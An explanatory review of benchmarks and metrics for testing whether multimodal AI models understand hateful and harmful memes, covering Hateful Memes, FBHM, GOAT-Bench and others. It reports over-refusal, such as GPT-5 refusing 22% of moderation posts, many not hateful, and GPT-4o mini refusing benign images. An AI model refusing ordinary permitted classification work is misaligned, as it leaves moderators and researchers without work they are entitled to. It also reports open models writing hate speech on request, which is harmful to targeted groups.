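# How to measure whether multimodal AI models understand harmful content

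## What it means for a model to understand harmful content

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video or audio, as well as text. Online platforms use such models to help decide whether a post breaks their rules, and researchers increasingly ask the models to explain the decision as well. Both tasks require harmful content understanding, which is the ability to recognise that content is harmful and correctly explain how and why. This ability is hard to measure because a model can classify a post correctly despite misinterpreting it, or interpret a post correctly but refuse to discuss it.

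Most of the research uses memes. *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes*, a 2022 survey by Sharma, Alam and colleagues, follows the media scholar Limor Shifman in defining a meme as a group of digital items that share some content, form or stance, and that many internet users circulate, imitate or transform. Researchers who test models usually use the word more narrowly, for a single image with a short text, shared online, whose meaning usually depends on both. The survey defines a harmful meme as one that could harm a person, an organisation, a community or society at large. The harms it lists include hate, offence, propaganda, harassment, violence and self-harm.

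The tests cover only part of that list. The survey found no work on automatically detecting memes about self-harm, though several datasets for hate existed at the time. "Hateful" is also narrower than "harmful". *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) counts a meme as hateful only if it attacks people, directly or indirectly, for a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Definitions of the wider terms are less settled. *Toxic Memes* (Martinez Pandiani, Tjong Kim Sang and Ceolin, 2024), a review of 158 computational papers, describes boundaries so fuzzy that some researchers treat toxicity as a kind of hate speech. A score for "harmful meme detection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the annotators used.

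### From a picture to a verdict

*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) describes a meme whose caption contains the word "blast". The word means a good time when the photograph shows friends dancing at a party, but it means an explosion when the photograph shows a man in traditional dress, which makes the meme a racist stereotype. Neither the caption nor the second photograph is harmful on its own, so a filter that checked them separately would have no reason to stop either.

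*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces H-VLI, a dataset built around how meaning shifts when text and image are combined. Each post has separate labels for the text, the image and the pair, each marked as hateful or not, which gives eight possible combinations. For example, a harmless text and a harmless image can be hateful together, while a text and an image that each look hateful can form satire.

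To get from the photograph to the verdict, a reader has to do roughly five things:

- perceive what is there (a man, his clothes, a line of text);
- identify the people and symbols, here by recognising whose traditional dress it is;
- supply background knowledge that is nowhere in the picture, namely the stereotype of such men as bombers;
- infer the message, which means noticing that the caption is a pun on that stereotype;
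- judge the message against a definition or policy.

Other researchers divide the process differently. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides an explanation into visual clues, identity links, knowledge and reasoning. These match the first four items but leave out the verdict, because the memes in *MemeBench* need not be harmful. *Beyond the Literal* (2026) uses two stages, literal observation and the inference of intent. *M-QUEST* (2026) uses a longer list that includes emotion and the community the meme targets as separate items. In each case, the steps describe what a complete explanation contains, not what happens inside a model, and an examiner can check each step in a written answer.

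These abilities are worth separating because a model can fail at one without failing at the others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked four multimodal models to classify 500 memes and justify each verdict. LLaVA-7B defended one verdict by citing the phrase "the most dangerous people on the planet", which appears nowhere in the meme. This is a failure of perception that more cultural knowledge would not have fixed.

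Identification can fail while the knowledge is sitting there unused. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From Meme to Threat*, showed seven open multimodal models 39 hateful memes and had three annotators rate the answers from 1 to 5. One family of memes uses the bowl haircut of Dylann Roof, a white supremacist who murdered nine Black churchgoers in 2015. A model described the symbol as a shield with a white onion on it. Once the researchers put the meme's name in the question, the model described it properly, and across the models scores for that family rose by more than 20%. (Names did not always help. The InstructBlip models tended to repeat the name and ignore the question.)

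Sometimes a model lacks the knowledge it needs. Sun and colleagues report that their system failed to flag one example because it did not recognize "dishwashers" as a term some internet users use for women. In another of their cases, the model failed to make an inference. A post paired a cheerful picture with a caption complaining of "weeds in the white roses", and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified it as harmless because it did not connect the weeds with the minority in the picture. A literal reading can also miss the point of a meme that isn't hateful. *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (2025) points out that "colored trashcans" accurately describes a certain gaming meme but leaves out the insult, which is that somebody's teammates are garbage.

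The judging step is different because two people who interpret a meme the same way can still disagree about whether it is harmful. Kiela and colleagues illustrate their challenge with the words "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. They call this meme "mean" but not hateful, which fits their definition because it doesn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic. It could well count as harmful under the wider definition of Sharma and colleagues. The hate speech definition also exempts attacks on terrorist organisations, but it counts equating such an organisation with an ethnic group as hateful. A model that hasn't been given these rules could get everything else right and still give the "wrong" answer.

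Most of the models in these examples are now old, and newer ones may fail less often. The examples are evidence that a model can succeed at one step and fail at another, but they don't show how often this happens today.

### Understanding, labelling, refusing and producing

A model might understand a hateful meme, label it correctly, refuse to discuss it, or produce similar material. Discussions of model safety often do not distinguish between these, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

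Examples of models labelling content correctly without understanding it are easy to find. Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a racist meme about Black children, in which the hateful words were "is this a shooting range". The model called the meme hateful, but it justified the label by citing a neutral phrase from the meme's template and did not mention those words. Measuring accuracy alone would count this answer as correct. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they asked eight models to detect irony, metaphor and other figurative meaning instead of hate. Two raters checked a sample of the explanations against 90 memes, and some explanations for correct labels included details that were not in the meme.

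A model's written justification is not a record of how it chose the label, so a model could classify a meme for good reasons and then explain itself badly. The bad explanation counts against the model even then, because "harmful content understanding" as defined above includes giving reasons for the label.

A model can also understand much of a piece of content and still misjudge it. Ma and colleagues quote a model's response to the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature, that described it as "a playful way to make light of certain cultural or social stereotypes". The model correctly identified the use of stereotypes but got the tone wrong, and so reached the wrong verdict.

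Refusals cause the most trouble for measurement. When Selvanayagam and Kurti ran GPT-4o mini on memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, it refused 144 of the 487 they managed to process. They then sent each refused image again without its caption. The model still refused 72 of them, including a common meme format showing Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, so those refusals did not require reading the image and caption together. The researchers attribute the other 72 refusals to the text, but they never sent the text alone, and the combination could have been the trigger. Their table of right and wrong answers also needs care. It is labelled as excluding refusals, but its cells add up to 487 rather than the 343 memes the model answered.

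Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort the 1,178 test posts in H-VLI into categories of hate, and it refused 261 (22%). No other model they ran the same way refused more than four. Annotators had marked 109 of the 261 posts as not hateful, so the refusals were a poor guide to whether a post was harmful. The refusals also depended on how the researchers framed the task. When they recast the task as a mock trial, with a prosecutor and a defender arguing over each post, GPT-5 refused only 77.

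A model's measured accuracy depends on how refusals are scored. Sun and colleagues leave refusals out, which gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 80.5% on the 917 posts it answered. If refusals count as errors, its accuracy on the full test is about 63%. If it would have got every refused post right, its accuracy would have been about 85%. The 63% figure is the relevant one for a platform that needs a decision on every post. As a measure of understanding, GPT-5's accuracy on the full test can only be placed between 63% and 85%.

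Producing hateful material is different from understanding it. The open models tested by Ma and colleagues refused none of the questions about what the memes meant, and explained many of them well. When four of these models received plain requests to write hate speech inspired by the memes, they refused between 5% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model. They refused no requests for jokes or slogans. An automatic toxicity classifier gave more than 40% of the hate speech responses a score above 0.7 out of 1. GPT-4V, a stronger closed model at the time, refused most questions related to hateful memes, which is one reason the study relied on human annotators. Neither willingness to answer nor refusal is a reliable sign of understanding, so GPT-4V's refusals don't show whether it understood the memes better or worse than the open models did.

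There is some evidence that this separation exists in models' internal representations as well as in their behaviour. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Labelling is the easiest of the four to score, and most published results are label scores. Suppose annotators have marked 20 of 100 posts as harmful, and a model then labels the same 100.

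| | Model flags the post | Model passes the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Annotators: harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model gets right, which here is 15 plus 70, or 85%. That is only five points higher than the score of a model that passed everything, which would get 80% and catch no harmful posts.

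Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Changing how many posts a model flags usually raises one and lowers the other. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 67% here. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Precision also changes with prevalence, the share of harmful posts in the set, even when the model behaves the same way.

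Many papers report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for "harmful" and the F1 for "harmless". In the table, the F1 for "harmless" is 90%, so macro F1 is about 79%. Macro F1 can reveal a failure that accuracy alone would hide. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral's open model Pixtral on a set in which two thirds of the memes are hateful. Its accuracy was 65% and its macro F1 was 42%. A program that answered "hateful" every time would get 67% and 40%, so Pixtral was labelling almost every meme hateful.

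Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If the rows of the table now stand for one human rater and the columns for another, the two agree on 85 of the 100 posts. One rater calls 20% of posts harmful and the other 25%, so if they labelled at random at those rates, they would both say "harmful" on 5% of posts and both say "harmless" on 60%, for a chance agreement of 65%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For comparison, the two raters in Zhou and colleagues' study reached 0.79 when judging explanations.

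### Kinds of test, and what can go wrong with them

A static benchmark tests every model on the same set of items with fixed answers. Red-teaming is a search for inputs on which a model fails. An arena ranks models using many pairwise comparisons of their answers.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A spelling test has poor construct validity if the answers are posted on the classroom wall. Bhaskar and colleagues offer a less obvious example in existing meme datasets. They wrote 500 base memes using 25 rhetorical devices, then made ten versions of each, changing only the group under discussion. GPT-5 mini had a macro F1 of 74% on the Hateful Memes dataset and 85% on a standard set of misogynistic memes, but only 50% on the new memes.

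The researchers conclude that models succeed on the older sets by exploiting regularities in the data. That may be part of the explanation, but their word "proves" is too strong, because they made the new set harder by design. They chose devices that current models already handled badly, including distorted fonts and racial slurs hidden in algebra. Still, the same model scored 85%, 74% and 50% on three tests that all seem to measure the detection of hateful memes, so none of those scores can represent the ability in general.

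A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when nothing relevant has changed. Chowdhury and colleagues found that LLaVA-7B's verdict on a Holocaust joke reversed when they added three worked examples to the prompt. Its answer to one prompt identified Nazi soldiers, while its answer to the other described an old black-and-white photograph of people doing no harm. Human labels also vary, so dataset creators report agreement between raters using kappa, or a version of it for more than two raters.

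Making a test's labels more reliable can make the test less valid. Agreement among H-VLI's annotators was initially 0.59 on 8,438 posts. Sun and colleagues then discarded 2,593 posts with no majority label and 276 whose majority label didn't match the one called for by the post's source or design. Agreement on the remaining 5,569 was 0.94. The filtering makes the test more reliable, but it presumably removed some of the ambiguous posts that moderators find hardest. The annotators had also seen hints from other models, which might have pushed them towards the same answers, so the researchers had them label 500 new posts without hints. Agreement was 0.57 before filtering and 0.94 after it, so the filtering accounts for nearly all of the rise.

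## The Hateful Memes Challenge: a test that needs both image and text

Facebook AI launched the Hateful Memes Challenge, a new dataset with a $100,000 competition, in May 2020. Models had scored well on several earlier tests that combined images and text, including ones that asked questions about photographs, while making little use of the images, because they could guess many of the answers from the wording alone. Kiela and colleagues aimed to fix this known weakness by building a dataset that would require models to use both the words and the picture.

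### Building the memes

The team started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that were not in English and memes with content such as nudity or calls to violence. They also discarded memes containing slurs, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture. About 46,000 candidates remained.

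The team did not want to publish memes whose creators were unknown, so annotators searched Getty Images' stock library for a picture that preserved each meme's meaning and laid the original caption over it. If they found no such picture, they dropped the meme. The dataset also supplies each caption as text, so a model does not have to read it from the image.

A separate group of annotators, each with four hours of training, then rated the rebuilt memes as definitely hateful, not sure or definitely not hateful. In the challenge's definition of hate, an "attack" could be violent or dehumanising speech, a claim that a group is inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate it. Mocking a hate crime also counted. The paper gives the number of raters per meme as three, but it also mentions five annotations per meme, and its example of a split vote has five votes. Agreement between raters, measured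 by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68. The majority decided the label where agreement was good, and experts decided it where votes were badly split. The team discarded any meme on which the experts also disagreed.

In the last step, which was new, annotators tried to make benign confounders for each hateful meme. These are copies with the smallest change to the image or text that stops the meme being hateful. If annotators could remove the hate by changing only the image, and also by changing only the text, the original was hateful only because of the combination. Otherwise, the image or the text was usually hateful by itself, and it was nearly always the text.

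*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) gives the resulting mix and describes the entry that came fourth in the competition. Facebook AI produced a second test set for the competition.

| Type of meme | Training set | First test set | Competition test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination | 1,300 | 400 | 729 |
| Hateful in one half alone | 1,750 | 100 | 0 |
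| Benign confounders | 3,200 | 400 | 597 |
| Confounders chosen because a model failed on them | 0 | 0 | 674 |
| Other harmless memes | 2,250 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The 400 confounders in the first test set are half changed-image copies and half changed-text copies.

### One meme and its two copies

Kiela and colleagues preferred not to print real hate speech, so they explain the method with the skunk meme, which is mean but not hateful. The same logic applies to hateful memes.

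| | Image | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a skunk | "love the way you smell today" | mean |
| Changed-image copy | roses | "love the way you smell today" | harmless |
| Changed-text copy | a skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | harmless |

A text-only classifier receives identical input for the original and the changed-image copy, so it must give both the same label and get one wrong. An image-only classifier has the same problem with the original and the changed-text copy. A classifier needs both the image and the text to get all three right. With only one of them, it can get at most two right, which is also the score of a program that calls everything harmless.

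This argument is conclusive for a complete trio but weaker for the test as a whole. The first test set contains 200 changed-image copies, and each can force at most one error on a text-only classifier. A text-only classifier that got everything else right would therefore score at least 80%. Real text-only classifiers score far lower, so the design works in practice, but the confounders alone do not reduce a text-only score to chance.

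A stricter score would give credit only when a model labelled all three memes in a trio correctly. Random guessing would then score 12.5% instead of 50%. However, the published results count each meme separately, and *MARMOT* (2021), a paper on combining image and text representations, notes that the released data do not mark each meme's type. Anyone who wants to score by trio has to reconstruct the trios first.

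### Scores in 2020

Facebook's first results are old, but they show that the test worked roughly as intended. On the first test set, where half the memes are hateful, two image-only classifiers scored 52% and 53%, and a text-only classifier scored 63%. The best multimodal model, a version of VisualBERT first trained on captioned photographs, scored 69.5%. A new group of trained annotators agreed with the official labels 84.7% of the time. The disagreements presumably include some wrong labels as well as annotator mistakes, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target.

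The competition ranked entries by a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful meme higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. The winner reached 0.845, according to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020), which called the real challenge "far from solved".

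The AUROC of 0.845 can't be compared directly with the annotators' 84.7% accuracy, because they are different measures taken on different test sets. In *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, Velioglu and Rose (2020) report both measures for their third-place entry, which had an AUROC of 0.811 and an accuracy of 76.5%, about eight points below the annotators' accuracy.

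The competition test set also included 674 confounders that Facebook AI had selected because VisualBERT misclassified them. Selecting items this way makes a test harder for the chosen model, and harder for other models to the extent that they make the same mistakes. The effect seems to have been limited here. Velioglu and Rose's entry, a majority vote among 27 versions of VisualBERT, still came third. One of Lippe and colleagues' systems, built on a different model called UNITER, had an AUROC of 0.791 on the first test set and 0.803 on the second. The two sets differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the selected memes were easy.

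### Scores on the same data in 2026

Two papers from 2026 report results for newer models on the Hateful Memes dataset. Bhaskar and colleagues, whose own benchmark is discussed below, used the first test set. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues used the competition set in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. In the table, "trained" means a model was trained on the Hateful Memes training data. The other models were prompted without that training.

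| Accuracy | First test set | Competition test set |
|---|---|---|
| Calling everything harmless | about 50% | about 63% |
| Text-only classifier, trained | 62.8% | 64% |
| Best 2020 baseline, trained | 69.5% | – |
| Third-place entry of 2020, trained | – | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | – | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 74.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 74.8% | 78.0–82.0% |
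| Annotators | 84.7% | – |

The two columns should be read separately because their shares of hateful memes differ. On the competition set, a text-only classifier barely beats a program that labels every meme harmless, as the designers intended.

A general-purpose model with no special training does not clearly beat the specialised systems of 2020. GPT-4.1 reached 74.1% when Kmainasi and colleagues told it to reason before answering, which is below the third-place entry from 2020. Training matters more, and ordinary training on the dataset raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, by 15 points. A variant built for step-by-step reasoning reached 82.0% after training on labels, explanations and reasoning traces, followed by reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may reflect better understanding, but some surely comes from learning what Facebook's annotators counted as hateful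 and whatever regularities the dataset contains. The memes have also been public since 2020, so any of the newer models may already have been trained on them.

One of the higher scores in the same paper should be set aside. Kmainasi and colleagues report 77.0% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.58 for Llama 4 Scout. By their count, 750 of the 2,000 memes are hateful, so a model with 77% accuracy must have a macro F1 of at least 0.70. The scores may leave out memes the model failed to answer, but the paper's ranking of this model can't be taken at face value.

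Their results also show that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised macro F1 by about two points on average but made all nine models' explanations less similar to the reference explanations. The researchers suspect a change of style, since the references are concise, and similarity to a reference is a poor measure of whether an explanation is right. Still, the better labels don't show that the explanations improved. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) describes a related training problem, in which a model taught to detect and explain hateful memes at the same time can end up worse at detection than one trained only on labels.

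None of the models in the table is among the strongest of 2026. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested larger models, but on HarMeme, a dataset of harmful memes about COVID-19 and US politics. Without further training, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.8%, GPT-5.5 69.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4%. The test has only 354 memes and uses a broader definition of harm, so these scores can't be compared directly with those in the table. Still, they make it unlikely that model size alone had solved the problem by the time these models were released.

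### Old shortcuts and new ones

There is decent evidence that the confounders removed one kind of shortcut, which is flagging a meme because of a single word. The insult "dishwasher" is among the ten most frequent words in memes that are hateful only when the image and text are combined, but it is also among the most frequent in the harmless copies with changed images. A model that learned to flag the word would be wrong about as often as it was right.

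In the training set, by contrast, more than half of the hateful memes are hateful in the image or text alone, almost always the text, so a model can reduce its errors a good deal during training by attending to words. Lippe and colleagues found that their models consequently did well on copies with new text and poorly on copies with a new image. (Their paper calls a copy with a new image a "text confounder" because it keeps the original text. Kiela and colleagues use the same term for a copy with new text, so mixing up the two conventions reverses the result.) Showing the model the difficult copies three times as often did not help much. In the one direct comparison on development data, the AUROC went from 79.8 to 79.6.

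The confounders also introduced a shortcut. In *Detecting Hate Speech in multi-modal Memes*, Das, Wahi and Li (2020) found that annotators had usually made the changed-text copies by describing the picture, as in "Skunks have a very particular smell." A model could therefore learn that a meme whose text matches its image is probably harmless. To exploit this, the researchers used another program to write a literal caption for each image and gave it to the classifier along with the meme. The accuracy of a simple baseline rose from 57% to 59%. The gain is small, and the paper doesn't report how many copies fit the pattern, so the size of the shortcut's effect is unknown.

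The two points matter less than the weakness the loophole reveals in the design. A model can check whether a caption describes a picture without any idea of what hate is, whom the meme attacks or which stereotype it uses. This check still meets the designers' requirement, because it takes both the caption and the picture. The confounders therefore show that a high score needs both image and text, but not that the model combined the two to work out the message.

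Lippe and colleagues' system missed hateful memes that depend on recognising Anne Frank or the Ku Klux Klan, and it struggled to tell which group a meme was about. These are failures of identification and knowledge, which a single score for "hateful or not" mixes with failures to connect the image and the text.

### Constructed memes and memes in circulation

Rebuilding the memes made the dataset legal to share and easy to use, but it also made the memes tidier than real ones. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) collected hateful and harmless memes from Pinterest and used them to test models trained on Facebook's data. They found that real memes come without a transcript, so software has to extract the text, and its mistakes lowered the multimodal models' scores. They also found that real memes are more varied. Many are screenshots of conversations or text on a plain background,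 rather than captions over stock photographs.

The selection process probably narrowed the content too. Memes with no substitute image were dropped, and a stock library is unlikely to have a substitute for the "Happy Merchant" caricature. The dataset would then have few of the in-jokes and private symbols of online subcultures, where much hateful material starts. It also excludes slurs, calls to violence and languages other than English.

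The share of a model's flags that are correct also depends on how common hateful memes are. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of hateful memes and 80% of harmless ones. On the first test set, where half the memes are hateful, 80% of its flags would be right. On a platform where one meme in a hundred is hateful, only about 4% would be. *Feels Bad Man* (2022) took a model trained on Facebook's data and tested it on 4chan memes, 57% of them harmless. This was somewhat more realistic, but still far from an ordinary feed. A score on the Hateful Memes dataset is best used to compare models on a particular kind of puzzle, and it gives little idea of how many mistakes a moderator would see.

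### FBHM: testing one device at a time

A single score also doesn't show which memes a model gets wrong, or why. If a model fails on a meme that attacks Muslims with sarcasm, the cause might be the target or the sarcasm, and an ordinary collection of memes has no matching example to show which. Bhaskar and colleagues built FBHM, published in May 2026, to separate these two causes. They borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers check one named behaviour at a time by looking only at inputs and outputs. Other researchers had already applied this method to written hate speech in HateCheck.

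Its 25 devices, which the researchers call "functions", fall into five families:

- visual formats and types of image;
- disguised text, such as colour codes that stand for races;
- layout and visual metaphor;
- devices that require reading between the lines, such as sarcasm and false sympathy;
- harmless contrasts, including counterspeech, which uses the vocabulary of hate in order to oppose it.

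Four researchers drew up about 800 candidate templates and kept the 500 that all four thought would work for every target. Each template has one version for each target: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. Two experts independently labelled the 500 base memes. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.84), but it was measured only on the base memes, and replacing one group with another can change whether a joke is an attack.

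The low overall scores of GPT-5 mini and Pixtral are typical. With no examples to learn from, the five general-purpose models had macro F1 scores between 42% and 52%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on the Hateful Memes data raised its accuracy on that dataset from 68.6% to 74.8%, but did not help with the new memes in FBHM, where its macro F1 went from 46.0% to 45.5%. InternVL3.5, another open model, showed the same pattern.

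The results by function come mainly from Qwen3-VL-8B with 32 worked examples in its prompt. It did worst on the harmless contrasts, flagging about three quarters of them as hateful. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini also often flagged counterspeech. All three models flagged harmless memes in distorted fonts, apparently because only the group's name was legible. The hateful memes they missed were often ironic, such as one that feigns tolerance and then announces "opposite day."

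Some of these "errors" are debatable. One of the largest clusters of memes labelled hateful that GPT-5 mini judged not hateful, with 42 examples, uses a joke about women going shopping and coming back with yet another tote bag. The caption alone expresses a stereotype, but it is hard to find in it the dehumanisation or claim of inferiority that the prompt's definition requires, though the image may make the joke nastier.

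The differences between target groups were smaller. Qwen's macro F1 was roughly 40% to 50% for each of the ten, so no single group explains the low overall score. The best thing about the design is that it allows this comparison, because an uneven result couldn't be explained by one group having harder memes. But a template that works for ten groups can't depend on a stereotype that belongs to only one of them, as the "blast" pun does, so FBHM probably requires less cultural knowledge than many real memes.

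Bhaskar and colleagues then raised Qwen's scores without changing its weights, by using 500 FBHM memes made from 50 templates to learn a small set of adjustments to its internal activations. Macro F1 on the other 4,500 memes rose from 46% to 73%, and every target group reached roughly 70% to 80%. The model remained weakest on the family of memes that require reading between the lines, with accuracy no higher than about 68%. The adjustments consist of about 131,000 numbers, which are unlikely to have taught the model much about the world. It probably already had most of the necessary knowledge but had not learned how the researchers would label these memes.

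The model may also have learned a new shortcut. The team checked 200 predictions by hand, sampled as evenly as possible across the families, and none of the harmless memes in the sample came from the visual formats or from the layouts and metaphors. The harmless contrasts, by design, contain no hateful memes. In those three families the format alone seems to give away the label, so a model that recognised the format could ignore the message. On layouts and metaphors, the adjustments raised the score of one version of Qwen from 53% to 92%, but a program that called every such meme hateful might well have scored higher. Changing the target ten times doesn't fix this, but adding harmless copies of the hateful memes, like those Facebook's annotators made in 2020, would.

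## GOAT-Bench: pooled datasets and the reliability of their labels

The Hateful Memes dataset and FBHM both test whether models can recognise hateful memes. *GOAT-Bench* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) aims to cover more kinds of abuse by pooling 6,626 posts from six existing datasets and testing multimodal models on five yes-or-no questions about them. Pooling takes less work than making new memes, but the benchmark inherits the earlier annotators' decisions about what counts as harmful, along with their mistakes. A model can then lose points for being right about a mislabelled meme, or for applying a different standard from the annotators'.

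### Five questions, six datasets

| Question | Source | Posts (yes / no) | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | GPT-4V accuracy | GPT-4V macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful? | Hateful Memes, competition test set | 750 / 1,250 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 71.3% |
| Misogynistic? | MAMI, memes about women | 500 / 500 | 50.0% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Offensive? | MultiOFF, memes about the 2016 US election | 305 / 438 | 59.0% | 61.8% | 61.3% |
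| Sarcastic? | MSD, tweets with pictures | 910 / 910 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 75.1% |
| Harmful? | Harm-C and Harm-P, memes about COVID-19 and US politics | 444 / 619 | 58.2% | 65.9% | 63.0% |

The basic prompt consists of the image, its text and a question such as "Is this meme hateful?" It doesn't define the adjective in the question, although the annotators had definitions.

Lin and colleagues used hand-written rules to turn each response into a yes or a no. If a response was still ambiguous, they concluded that the model could not make the judgement. They seem to have counted such responses as errors. MMGPT, a small open model, scored 29% on offensiveness, although answering "yes" every time would have earned it 41%, and that is hard to explain otherwise. If so, a refusal lowers a model's score as much as a wrong verdict does, and the published scores don't separate the two.

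### Scores in 2024 and since

GPT-4V came first of the 11 models in the original test, with an overall macro F1 of 70.29%. The best open model, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, reached 61.14%. The overall figure is the plain average of the five task scores, so the 743 offensiveness memes count for as much as the 2,000 hateful and harmless ones. (The overall accuracy of 72.17% is different, because it pools all the posts.)

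GPT-4V's much lower score on offensiveness than on misogyny isn't enough to establish a weakness in the model. Each question has its own memes and annotators, so the offensiveness memes may be harder or their labels worse, and the benchmark provides no way to separate these explanations.

Lin and colleagues trained the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on about 2,000 labelled examples. Its macro F1 on the harmfulness question rose from 58% to 72%, almost nine points above GPT-4V. As with Qwen on FBHM, much of the gain probably came from learning the annotators' conventions for what counts as harmful.

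Some of GPT-4V's errors clearly came from the model rather than from wrong labels. One meme shows Adolf Hitler at a desk with the caption "mmm...this gas bill is getting expensive". GPT-4V described the meme as a person absorbed in paperwork and a universal complaint about the cost of living, and classified it as harmless.

The next generation of models hardly improved on these results. In a later round, GPT-4o scored 70.74%, or 71.04% with a prompt to think step by step. GPT-4V had already reached 71.23% with the same prompt. Researchers kept using the benchmark, for instance to test a new detection method in *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025). *They Said Memes Were Harmless-We Found the Ones That Hurt* (2026) wrongly expands "Harm-C/P" as harmful content and propaganda, when the letters stand for COVID-19 and politics.

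Scores for newer models come mostly from the component datasets. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) measured 80% accuracy for GPT-5.1 on a sample of Hateful Memes, without training it on the dataset. GPT-4V and GPT-4o both scored 71.7% on the hatefulness question in GOAT-Bench. The samples differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly, but it is large enough that some of it probably reflects real improvement.

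The test set-up can matter nearly as much as the model. In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on what seem to be the same 2,000 Hateful Memes, and it scored only 63.1%. Their prompt stated a rule against attacks on protected groups, while Lin and colleagues asked only whether the meme was hateful.

Models may also have seen the test data in training. *MemeArena* (2025) reports macro F1 scores for GPT-4o of 75%, 70% and 81% on three harmful-meme datasets. GPT-4o's lead over other models was larger on these labels than on analysing memes, and the researchers suspect that it had seen the test data in training. Lin and colleagues argue that leaked answers would have produced much higher scores than they saw. But partial leakage could also raise a poor score to a mediocre one.

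### What filtering and merging do to a score

The original labels in GOAT-Bench came from hashtags on the posts or from moderators. A professional linguistic annotator then relabeled the posts, and Lin and colleagues kept those where the annotator agreed with the original label.

A filter like this raises scores even when the models stay the same. Suppose a pool has 80 clear memes and 20 disputed ones, and a model gets 90% of the clear ones and half of the disputed ones right. Its accuracy is 82%, which rises to 90% if the researchers drop the disputed memes. As in H-VLI, some of the dropped memes are hard cases rather than mistakes.

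In GOAT-Bench, though, the filter seems to have removed very little. The hatefulness task has 2,000 memes, the same number as the whole competition test set. If the annotator had disagreed with Facebook's labels as often as the trained annotators did in 2020, the filter would have removed about 300 memes. Either the annotator accepted every label, perhaps because they could see the original label, or the researchers did not apply the filter to this task. The 500–500 and 910–910 splits in two other tasks also look more like untouched or rebalanced sets than filtered ones. In any case, one person's second opinion can't show how much several careful people would disagree.

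Harm-C and Harm-P originally had three harmfulness classes, "very harmful", "somewhat harmful" and "not harmful". Lin and colleagues merged the first two. *MIND* (2025), which calls the middle class "partially harmful", merges them too and cites four earlier papers that did the same.

Merging the very harmful and partially harmful labels makes much of the score depend on the most debatable boundary, the one between partially harmful and harmless. Suppose that of 100 memes, 10 are very harmful, 30 are partially harmful and 60 are harmless. A model that correctly follows a policy of flagging only very harmful memes would have a recall of 25% and an accuracy of 70% under the merged labels. A model that missed all 10 very harmful memes but caught 20 of the partially harmful ones would have a recall of 50%. Most platforms would prefer the first model, but the merged score ranks it lower.

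### MemeMind: relabelling under one definition

One way to handle datasets that define harm differently is to relabel them all under a single definition. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Recognition to Reasoning* for 43,223 memes from Hateful Memes, HarMeme, MAMI, MET (a collection of metaphorical memes) and ToxiCN-MM (a Chinese collection). In the resulting dataset, MemeMind, a meme is labeled harmful if it fits any of five categories: discrimination, offensiveness, violence, vulgarity or antagonism.

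GPT-4o drafted a label and an explanation for each meme, and two other models checked the drafts. All three models agreed on 88.6% of the memes. Human experts then reviewed the drafts for those memes and still corrected 16% of them. They annotated the remaining memes from scratch.

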